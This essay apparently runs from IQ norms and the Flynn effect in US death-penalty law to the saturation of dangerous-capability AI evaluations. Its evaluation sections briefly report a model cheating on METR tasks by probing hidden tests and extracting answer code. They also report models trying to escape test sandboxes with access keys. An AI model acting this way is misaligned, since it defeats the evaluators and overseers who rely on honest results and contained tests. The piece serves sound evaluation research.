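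The number of diagnoses therefore rose and fell with the publisher's schedule for releasing new tests. Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo* reports that rates of mental retardation were lowest shortly before a test was replaced and rose sharply again when the new one arrived. National figures for placement in mental retardation programmes fit this pattern. They fell for twelve years, then began to rise shortly after the WISC-III came out in 1991. The decline may also have had other causes, including schools' concern that they were placing too many minority children in these programmes.

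Children diagnosed with emotional disturbance also scored lower on a newer test, but those who changed tests were no more likely to lose or change their diagnosis than those who didn't. Schools don't use an IQ cut-off of 70 to diagnose emotional disturbance. The sample of 109 children was too small to rule out a modest effect, but the result suggests that old norms do most harm where a decision depends on a fixed score.

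Many of the people making these decisions did not know about the problem. In about 2008, according to the same paper, roughly a third of the directors of school psychology and counselling programmes said they knew little or nothing about the Flynn effect. The errors also affected people after they left school. Winter and colleagues point out that a teenager who moves to an adult test with old norms may score too high to keep a diagnosis of intellectual disability, and may then lose disability benefits that depend on it.

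### The death penalty after *Atkins*

In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the US Supreme Court held that executing people with intellectual disabilities violates the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cruel and Unusual Punishments Clause's Ban on Executing the Intellectually Disabled* (2026), the Court thought that such people were less to blame for their crimes, and that the threat of execution was less likely to deter them because they were less able to control their conduct.

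The Court left each state to decide who qualifies, but referred to a medical definition with three parts: intellectual functioning well below average, serious difficulty with everyday skills, and onset before the age of 18. A defendant generally has to prove all three, so a wrongly low IQ score is not enough to establish the claim. But a state with a strict IQ limit may reject a claim because of a wrongly high score, without considering the other two parts.

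To illustrate the danger, Flynn imagines identical twins who are both later convicted of murder. In 1975, when they are 11, one takes the new WISC-R at school and scores 67. The other goes to a school that is still using up its copies of the old WISC, and scores 74.35. Under a strict cut-off of 70, only the first twin is spared execution. *Secular Changes in Intelligence* (2019) similarly compares a person who scores 68 on a current test with one who scores 75 on an obsolete test, and calls the result a lottery.

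### Subtracting 0.3 points a year

The usual correction estimates what a person would have scored on up-to-date norms:

corrected IQ = IQ − 0.3 × (year of the test − year of the norms)

Someone who scored 75 in 1990 on norms from 1972 would have a corrected IQ of 75 − 0.3 × 18 = 69.6, just below the cut-off. For Flynn's twins, the correction is 0.9 points for one and 8.25 for the other, which gives both a corrected IQ of 66.1. Winter and colleagues report that the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities recommends this correction. The American Psychiatric Association tells clinicians in its diagnostic manual to take the Flynn effect into account.

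The corrected score depends on the rate used. At the average rate in Trahan's meta-analysis, 2.31 points a decade, the 1990 score would become 70.8, just above the cut-off. But the appropriate rate is the one for that test in those years. Flynn's figure for the WISC-R and its successor is 0.312 points a year, which gives 69.4, just below the cut-off. A rule that lets tenths of a point in one person's score decide a case requires more precision than an IQ test can provide.

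Prosecutors have used this uncertainty to argue against any correction. In 2008, the prison warden in a Virginia case, *Winston v. Kelly*, asked a federal court to exclude a psychologist's corrected scores because no one knew the exact rate of gain. Flynn's published estimates, each based on a pair of tests, ranged from a small loss to a gain of 0.917 points a year. Flynn replied that all the extreme estimates came from pairs of tests whose norms were at most seven years apart. An error of 2 points changes the estimated rate by 0.33 points a year when the norms are six years apart, but by only 0.12 when they are 17 years apart.

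Flynn also compared an IQ scored on old norms to a town clock that nobody has put forward for summer time. Three passers-by may disagree about whether it is 55, 60 or 65 minutes slow, but a court that accepted the clock's time because they disagreed would choose the one answer that everyone knows is wrong. This argument is strong for tests given before 2006, because the evidence for a substantial gain in that period is good. It is weaker for recent tests, because the size of the gain is now in doubt.

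### Objections to the correction

Flynn argues that every IQ is a comparison with a reference sample, so an outdated sample makes everyone's score wrong, including that of a defendant who hasn't "gained" anything. He is replying to opponents, who often say that the Flynn effect describes populations and that nobody can know whether it applies to a particular defendant.

This answers the objection in its usual form, but some uncertainty about individuals remains because the subtests' norms went out of date at different rates. By Flynn's own figures for Wechsler's adult scale, scores rose between 1953–54 and 2006 by 3.8 points on the similarities subtest but only 0.7 on arithmetic, where the standard deviation for a subtest is 3. Two people with an IQ of 75 on old norms could therefore need different corrections if one did relatively well on similarities and the other on arithmetic. Subtracting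 0.3 points a year gives both the same correction, though an expert with the subtest results could allow for the difference.

A second difficulty is that gains may be smaller, or even negative, near the cut-off. Platt and colleagues found that scores had fallen among American teenagers with IQs below 70, but they used a single reasoning test. Results from full IQ tests suggest that gains near the cut-off are about the usual size. Low-scoring adults showed the same gap between the WAIS-III and the WAIS-IV as other adults, and the low-scoring children in Kanaya's records lost as many points as the usual rate predicts. For older Wechsler norms, the evidence therefore favours making the full correction near the cut-off.

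A test's reference sample can also be faulty, and Flynn suspected that the WAIS-III's was. He had lowered his estimate of the resulting score inflation from 2.34 points to 1.65, and was close to withdrawing the criticism, when he received two more comparisons. After adjustment for the age of the norms, 148 college students had scored on average 8.64 points higher on the WAIS-III than on one rival test, and 99 other people had scored 6.77 points higher than on another. The usual correction for old norms would be too small to offset errors that large. Flynn wanted defendants with WAIS-III scores to take two newer tests instead.

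Winter and colleagues describe the case of a man they call Jerome D., who had a new sentencing hearing in 2024. His state allowed a diagnosis of intellectual disability only if the corrected IQ was 75 or lower.

| Year | Test | IQ | Age of norms (years) | Corrected at 0.3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | WISC-III | 77 | 2 | 76.4 |
| 2000 | WAIS-III | 78 | 5 | 76.5 |
| 2005 | WAIS-III | 81 | 10 | 78 |
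| 2009 | WAIS-IV | 78 | 1.5 | 77.5 |
| 2024 | WAIS-IV | 80 | 16.5 | 75 |

Only the last corrected score qualified, even though the uncorrected score of 80 was his second highest. The corrected score was enough for a diagnosis, together with evidence that he met the other two parts of the definition. Winter and colleagues calculated a slower rate from the WAIS-5, 1.2 points a decade. At that rate, the correction would have been 2 points, and his score of 78 would not have qualified him for a diagnosis.

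A score of 78 also fits his earlier results better than 75 does, but scores vary by several points from one test to another, so one man's record can't show which rate is right. If Flynn's estimate of 1.65 points for the WAIS-III is correct, Jerome D.'s score on that test in 2000 falls to 74.85, and he qualifies on it instead. Two reasonable decisions about norms could therefore change the outcome in opposite directions.

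Winter and colleagues ask courts and professional bodies to reconsider the 3-point correction. They measured the slower rate only for roughly 2007 to 2023, so it should apply only to that period and is no reason to reduce the correction for a test someone took at school in 1990.

### How the courts divided

Winter and colleagues write that courts have typically applied the correction since *Atkins*. That seems too strong. In support of the correction, they quote Reynolds and colleagues, whose 2010 paper on the failure to apply it was subtitled "Standard practice of today maybe, but certainly malpractice of tomorrow".

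Rulings differ widely. In *Walker v. True* (2005), a federal appeals court told the trial judge to consider a prisoner's evidence about the Flynn effect. That same year, in *Bowling v. Commonwealth*, Kentucky's highest court refused to make any allowance for the effect, because the state's law set the limit at 70 and did not mention ageing norms. In *Ex parte Cathey* (2014), the highest criminal court in Texas let judges consider the Flynn effect when deciding how far to trust a score, but not subtract points for it.

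In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that ended an intellectual disability claim whenever the defendant scored above 70. The Congressional Research Service explains that courts must treat a score as a range and consider evidence about everyday skills when someone scores 75 or below. The range allows for chance errors, such as lucky guesses or a bad night's sleep, which can raise or lower a score. It isn't designed for the error from old norms, which only raise scores as long as the population's test performance is improving. Someone who would score 69 on new norms can expect about 76.5 on 25-year-old norms, which is above the range protected by *Hall*.

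Alabama sentenced Joseph Clifton Smith to death for a murder in 1997. He had taken five IQ tests and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. A federal judge found it a close case, considered other evidence, and concluded that Smith was intellectually disabled. The Supreme Court agreed to decide how courts should weigh several scores together, but dismissed the case, *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), without answering the question. The vote was five to four, according to Alabama Daily News, and the dismissal left the ruling in Smith's favour in place.

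Justice Sotomayor explained in a separate opinion that the parties agreed there was no single correct method, and that the lower courts had not examined the alternatives. Justice Alito, dissenting, wanted to give courts guidance and described three acceptable methods: combining the scores statistically, taking the median, or asking an expert where the scores cluster. Smith's median score was 74. Alito argued that without such rules, a defendant's life would depend on which expert the judge believed. Flynn had described the same problem, writing that he had never seen a defence expert find a convicted murderer mentally competent, or a prosecution expert find one disabled.

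None of the opinions addresses the age of the norms behind Smith's scores. This omission matters because combining scores reduces chance errors but not an error that all the tests share. For example, a man who would score 69 on new norms might take five tests whose norms each add 5 points, so his scores would average about 74. If each test has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the 95 per cent range for a single score of 74 is about 68 to 80, which includes his correct score. The range for the average of all five is about 71 to 77, which excludes it, so the extra tests would make a court more confident in a score that is too high.

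Alito also suggested that a person's higher scores are likely to be the more accurate ones, because anxiety or lack of effort can lower a score but there is "no reason why" a test would overestimate someone's intelligence. However, both old norms and practice can raise scores. Winter and colleagues describe a death-row prisoner, Justin C., who scored 72 when he was first tested at ten and a half. He scored 76 nine months later and 87 at twelve and a half, when he was taking the same test for the third time. After 12 years without a test, he scored 73. He may have done badly on purpose the last time to avoid execution, but that can't explain the 72 he got as a child.

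### Relative thresholds for AI

An IQ of 70 was meant to mark disability, but testers defined it as a position in the population, so its meaning changed as the population's test performance improved. Under the old norms, fewer children fell below 70 in 1971 than in 1948, although nobody had decided that fewer were disabled.

AI developers can make a similar mistake if they define a model's danger by how much it adds to what people can already do. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Suppose 10 per cent of amateurs complete a dangerous laboratory task using only the internet, and 20 per cent complete it with the model. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Two years later, the comparison group can also use older AI models that anyone can download, and 18 per cent of the group succeeds. The model now adds only 2 points and might fall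 below the developer's threshold, although a fifth of the amateurs who use it can still complete the task.

The smaller figure correctly measures how much this model adds to the existing danger, but the total danger may still be large. New norms could correct the cut-off at 70, because people with intellectual disabilities have to cope in the society of their own time, but a newer comparison group can't correct a danger threshold. A developer has to record the 20 per cent success rate as well as the difference between the groups, and set at least one threshold on the share of people who succeed.

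## What can dangerous-capability tests still show once AI models reach the top?

A fixed danger threshold is useful only if a test can show which side of it a model is on, which requires a test where the best models can still score higher. Many benchmarks in general use are saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues applied their saturation index to 60 widely used language benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they label high, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

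### How widespread is saturation?

The total of 29 depends on how the index treats sample size. It counts a 400-question benchmark as only 20 questions. If the best and fifth-best models score 92 and 88 per cent on such a benchmark, the index is 0.84 when calculated with 20 questions and 0.03 when calculated with all 400. With all 400, the gap between the models is 1.89 standard errors, and an ordinary significance test requires 1.96. A low index therefore doesn't guarantee that the test can tell the top models apart.

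Saturation was correlated mainly with a benchmark's age and size. About 43 per cent of the benchmarks released in the previous two years were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together. The 43 per cent figure is more worrying for developers, because it means a new benchmark has a good chance of being saturated within two years.

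The other consistent predictor was the number of questions. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. If the example above had 1,600 questions instead of 400, with the same scores, the index would fall from 0.84 to 0.70. Adding questions makes small differences easier to detect without making the test harder.

The study also found that keeping a benchmark's questions private made no clear difference to whether it was saturated, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the true rate among private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. The finding is a reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but very weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

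These were mostly general benchmarks, and the index measures whether the top models can be told apart. A dangerous-capability test has a somewhat different purpose, which is to show whether a model could be dangerous. If the five best models all score about 15 per cent on a hacking test, the index is close to 1, but the test may still be good evidence that none of them is dangerous. If the best model scores 99 per cent and the fifth-best 85 on a 400-question test, the index is only 0.06 because the test ranks the models well, but the test can't rule out danger from any of them.

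### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed how eight AI companies tested whether their models could help amateurs make biological weapons. They point out that a poor score on these benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is "highly ambiguous".

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous ability, and a model with that ability would pass the test 95 per cent of the time. How much the result should change the developer's estimate depends on how often a model without the ability would also pass.

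| Chance that a harmless model passes | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 70% |
| 60% | 3% | 28% |
| 95% | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, the test is about as hard as the harmful act, so passing and failing are both informative. The middle row is closer to most real tests, which are easier than the act. Failing still lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 20 per cent to 3 per cent, but passing raises it only to 28 per cent. In the bottom row, nearly every new model passes, whether or not it is dangerous, so the developer learns nothing from the test.

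A low score is reassuring only if the model properly attempted the task. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, gave an unreleased model a protein-design task. After adjusting for refusals, SecureBio found it about as good as leading models, but the model refused so often that the testers could not analyse its results much further.

A test that the best models have saturated can still help rule out dangerous capabilities in weaker models. If the leading models score 97 per cent and a small model that anyone can download scores 20, the low score is still evidence that the small model lacks those capabilities. The test can also help check safeguards. If the helpful-only version of a model scores 95 per cent and the version on sale scores 5, the safeguards are blocking most of the test's requests, at least when nobody is trying to get round them. Neither use measures how dangerous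 the developer's strongest model would be without safeguards.

### How METR measures autonomous work

The best-known measure of autonomous work is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

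The procedure appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

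Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is 2 hours and k is 1, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success on a two-hour task, 80 per cent on a half-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

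How long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons look well suited to danger thresholds because they are criterion-referenced, have a unit that people understand, and have no maximum value. But METR can only measure horizons that its tasks are long enough to test. In February 2026 it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly saturated the tasks, which makes it very hard to distinguish between levels of ability in this range.

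The formula shows why the upper end of the interval is so high. With k set at 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a model with a 60-hour horizon would have these chances of success:

| Human time for the task | 12-hour horizon | 60-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 98% |
| 4 hours | 75% | 94% |
| 16 hours | 43% | 79% |

Only the long tasks separate the two models clearly, and METR had few of them. Its set at the time included 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. It also acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few tasks in the whole set.

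A test near its ceiling can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, even long after it has stopped showing an upper limit. If a developer had set its threshold at 40 hours, about a working week, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 could not have ruled out that the model had crossed it. But the lower end of the interval is good evidence that the model could do half of the software tasks that take an expert about five hours, so a developer with a four-hour threshold could have concluded that the model had crossed it.

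### When small choices change the result

When only a few tasks separate the strongest models, decisions about how to analyse the results matter more. In March 2026 METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent and changed those for earlier models less. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

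Cheating makes a larger difference. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

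Suppose a model solves 8 of 20 long tasks honestly, cheats on 6 and fails 6. Its success rate is 70 per cent if testers count cheating as success, 40 per cent if they count it as failure, and 57 per cent if they leave out the tasks it cheated on. The highest figure includes work the model didn't do, but the lowest may understate its ability, because nobody knows whether it could have solved any of those tasks honestly. The highest figure is the cautious choice for ruling out a dangerous capability, and finding ways around a test's rules is itself an ability that worries safety researchers.

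The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and allowed for errors in these times. METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up and would presumably have needed longer. Including the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, time horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of 12 hours could then mean 5 hours or 28.

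The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. If every human time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon is too, and the ratio between an old model and a new one stays the same. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single time horizon, but a threshold applies to the level a model has reached, so it depends on the less reliable measure.

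Another problem is that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how the two are related. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were steadily harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller step for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early doublings in AI time horizons may therefore have been easier to achieve than later ones.

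### A harder set of tasks

In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The report's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that leading models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

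At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. A set with tasks up to ten times as long as current models can manage would therefore stay useful for about a year, and it would require knowing how long those tasks take people. Most human times in the new set are estimates. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of paid work, even if nobody failed.

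METR also added a few open-ended tasks that no program can mark. In one, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged the results. According to Faisal, none of the designs was good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 was graded "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

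Models still score well below the maximum on these tasks, so for now the tasks can provide limited evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model that can't design a usable evaluation is unlikely to be able to replace the researchers who do. But there are only a few such tasks, and human judges have to score them, so they give little idea of how quickly models are improving.

### Biology tests and expert scores

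Models saturated the biology tests earlier. According to Ho and Berg, automatically marked question sets made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's tests for biological risk in mid-2025, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had largely saturated two of the three public benchmarks that companies used most often. One was the biology section of WMDP, which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg thought that many of them resembled a science quiz. The other was LAB-Bench, which tests the skills of a research assistant, such as finding an error deliberately inserted into a published laboratory procedure.

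The third, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers troubleshooting in complex laboratory work and draws on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. By June 2025 models had passed that level but still had room to improve.

Experts averaged 22.1 per cent on the test SecureBio developed, so it is easy to confuse outscoring them with answering most questions correctly. A model that scores 45 per cent has more than twice the expert average but still gets more than half of the questions wrong. It would nevertheless cross a danger threshold set at the expert average. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard with more than three years of results for models from nine companies. Leading models have passed the expert baselines, and their scores are still rising.

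The format of the questions can also determine whether a test looks saturated. OpenAI uses a version of ProtocolQA, a section of LAB-Bench, that requires short written answers instead of multiple choice. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8 per cent on it in 2026, against an expert baseline of 54, although models had come close to full marks on the multiple-choice version. The written format is probably the better guide, because someone who needs help with a laboratory procedure does not have four answers to choose from.

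In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report from the research institute RAND, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to the tasks in such benchmarks to study what AI can do now that it could not do before. Many tasks no longer provided any information, but a group of harder tasks still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers had theoretical reasons to connect with real-world risks.

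An overall percentage can hide gains of this kind. Suppose every recent model solves the same 340 of a benchmark's 400 tasks. An older model solves those and 20 of the other 60, while a new one solves those and 40 of the others. Their overall scores are 90 and 95 per cent, which looks like a small improvement near the ceiling, but the new model solves twice as many of the remaining 60 tasks. A developer that publishes only the total leaves out the most useful part of its results. It still needs evidence that the hard tasks are relevant to the danger, because a question can be hard for reasons unrelated to making a weapon.

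Many companies' other biology tests are hard to interpret simply because outsiders know very little about them. Ho and Berg cite an experiment that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4. The company compared how well people planned a biological attack on paper with and without the model's help, and defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would be 125 per cent, which would be impossible if scores were capped at 100. Readers couldn't tell whether they were, because Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores.

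### Cyber tests outgrown by mid-2026

Cyber tests were in a similar state by the summer of 2026. Older tests gave models isolated tasks, such as a staged hacking puzzle or an already fixed software flaw. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. By the end of 2025, Armadin had concluded that these benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless".

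Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so it benefits if people think the public tests are obsolete. Its agents also had extra training and help from human experts, so they scored higher than an ordinary user would with the same models. This is still a fair way to test whether a dangerous capability can be ruled out, because skilled attackers can add training and expertise too. A test without that extra help could give false reassurance.

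Slater told Axios that existing tests cover "the most bare bones fundamentals" and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. He doesn't conclude that the models can carry out serious attacks. He wants tests of longer attacks in realistic networks that also record how much effort and money an attack takes. A benchmark released in June 2026 by the testing company Irregular comes closer to this by checking whether a model can run its own code on someone else's computer, gain greater control of a system and reach a restricted network.

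Cost is useful to record because it can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100 per cent. Two models may both succeed in every simulated attack, but if one needs $5,000 of computing and the other $50, the second makes attacks available to many more people.

More realistic tests are also riskier. Slater reports that models try to break out of the isolated computers where companies test them, in one case using access keys to reach the wider cloud system. Testers then have to limit what the model can access, which makes the test less like a real network.

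### Has the danger arrived, or do the tests omit the hard part?

A near-perfect score on a dangerous-capability test may mean that the model can help someone cause the harm. The score could also be high because the test covers only the parts of the task that are easy to turn into questions, and leaves out the practical steps that stop most people.

The same score can fit both, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an amateur has to succeed at the planning stage and the practical stage of a harmful project. A model raises the chance of success at planning from 20 to 90 per cent but doesn't help with the practical stage.

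| Chance of success at the practical stage | Whole project without the model | Whole project with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 45% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

A test of planning would give the same result in both rows. The model also makes success 4.5 times as likely in both, so an uplift study that reported only the ratio wouldn't distinguish them either. The rows differ in the final column, and filling it in requires measuring the practical stage.

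In biology, sceptics have good reason to point to the difficulty of the practical stage. Ho and Berg discuss two of their objections. One is that laboratory work depends on physical skills that people learn by doing and no written test measures. The other is that making a virus requires an expensive laboratory that is hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg give these arguments some weight but don't find them decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to consider physical skill much more important than other obstacles, and many people already have access to suitable laboratories. A good score on a test of practical troubleshooting should also worry anyone who argued that models lacked practical knowledge in general.

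RAND's finding supports the same conclusion. Models have improved on difficult tasks that researchers connect with real risks, not only on textbook questions, which makes it harder to believe that the tests missed everything important. These gains don't prove that an amateur could complete the physical work.

The argument from missing steps is weaker for cyberattacks, because a model with a computer and an internet connection can carry out every stage of an attack itself, without any physical skill. The steps missing from older tests, such as moving through an unfamiliar network without setting off alarms, are also software tasks. They may be much harder than a staged puzzle, but nothing suggests that they are beyond the kind of ability that has been improving.

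The evidence conflicts most on autonomous research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons derived from METR's measurements with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use among their own staff. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the derived horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

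Ratios of that size support the view that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work hard. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified so that a newcomer can attempt them, and METR found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when it is marked automatically. But Naam inferred the longer horizons from models' scores on Epoch AI's index, which adds uncertainty. The 80 per cent standard is also very sensitive to bad tasks. If more than a fifth of the requests that staff make are impossible as stated, even a perfect model could not reach 80 per cent, and its horizon would appear almost zero.

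The gap also matters less for safety than for economic forecasting. An attacker who can try a hundred times doesn't need a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but a company that wants to hand its research over to a model needs a much more reliable one.

### Decisions made without a decisive test

AI companies have had to decide how to treat their models without knowing which explanation is right. One approach is to treat a model as dangerous once tests can no longer rule that out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter protections against biological and similar weapons as a precaution. Its policy requires those protections at a level called ASL-3. Anthropic had determined that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", though it had not shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified, even though they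 judged that the existing tests were not strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make such weapons.

OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having "High" cyber capability, a rating in its safety framework that requires additional safeguards. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out.

This approach suits a test that can no longer distinguish between the most capable models, because a saturated score is enough to trigger the precautions. But it works only once for each threshold. After a company adopts the stricter protections, it has to decide whether its next model needs even stricter ones, and the old test can't help because the previous model had already reached the top score.

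When Claude Opus 4.6 reached this point, Anthropic relied on its survey of 16 staff, who said the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher.

The staff had used the model in their own work, so their survey answers could account for the model's poor judgment, misunderstood instructions and other practical difficulties that automatic benchmarks leave out. But all 16 worked for a company that wanted to release the model, and nobody had checked how accurate such judgments usually are. People who have used a model for only a few weeks may also not know what it can do with better instructions. Surveying more of the same staff would not have resolved any of these doubts.

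Outside testers can give a more independent opinion, but it isn't always more precise. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. It had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model met any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

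METR had much greater access for its later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It tried to estimate how much AI was accelerating the company's research, instead of checking whether one model could pass a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the main result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to the research.

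Even this direct measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, which Naam describes as the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. The interval includes values well below and well above a doubling. The central estimate also covers acceleration from all causes, not only AI. If the pace doubled and AI accounted for between half and all of the increase, the pace without AI would have been between 1 and 1.5 times its original level, so AI would have multiplied it by between 1.3 and 2.

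Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. Under its policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such an acceleration. Anthropic said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models.

Acting on a forecast avoids waiting for a test to confirm a danger that may already exist, but it makes the decision harder to check. Other people can try to reproduce a test score, while a company's expectations depend on plans and results that it keeps private. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it, so outside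 researchers who read METR's conclusions can't tell whether they would have drawn the same ones.

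## Which of the testers' remedies work for dangerous AI capabilities?

Outsiders who want to check a company's safety decision need a test or other evidence that can show whether a model has crossed a fixed danger threshold. Intelligence testers kept their tests usable by setting new norms, adding harder questions and linking editions. They designed these methods mainly to compare people. For a dangerous capability, a method is useful only if it helps to show what a model can do, regardless of how other models perform.

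### New norms

New norms would do no harm on a leaderboard. A company choosing between two models wants to know which is better today, and resetting the average every month wouldn't change their order. But new norms are misleading when measuring dangerous capabilities, because they hide any progress that all the models share.

A threshold can also depend on a norm in a less obvious way. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's policy defines dramatically accelerated research. Overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work, and AI, rather than more computing power, has to be a plausible cause. The old rate serves as the reference sample, and the definition works as long as that rate stays fixed. If the company instead compared each year with the one before, and progress rose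 from 15 points a year on some index to 30 and stayed there, the ratio would be 2 in the first year at the new rate and 1 in the second, even though research was still moving twice as fast as it used to.

The choice of period matters too, because progress on Epoch AI's index had already nearly doubled in pace in April 2024. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40 per cent in October 2024. Anthropic's wording partly avoids this problem by using the fastest earlier rate, but someone still has to decide when AI began to contribute much. A past rate is a safe standard only if the company writes down the rate and the period in advance.

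### Harder tests and their cost

Harder questions are the most direct remedy for a ceiling, and developers should use them where they can, but they can be expensive. In early 2026, a METR researcher estimated that the 3,200 hours of specialist work needed to time people on 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of the tasks themselves. Two years earlier, many academics had been shocked that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000.

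Human baselines for shorter tasks are much cheaper. For *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) hired biologists to do three tasks that combine molecular biology with programming. The biologists had up to five hours for each task and earned $200 for finishing it. They worked 175 hours in total, so the baseline cost roughly $7,000. At the same rate of about $40 an hour, METR's 3,200 hours would cost about $130,000, but specialists who can complete a four-day task may charge more.

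The cheap baseline also gives limited information. Nine to 13 experts attempted each task, so in the smallest group, one person scoring 100% instead of zero would raise the average by 11 percentage points. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert working under a five-hour limit, but this doesn't show whether models have overtaken the best experts, or experts given a month.

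Time may be scarcer than money. If models catch up with a new set of tasks within about a year of the start of work on it, and a team spends nine months writing the tasks and timing people on them, the tasks will be useful for only about three months after publication. The METR researcher expected that by mid-2027, if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the leading models.

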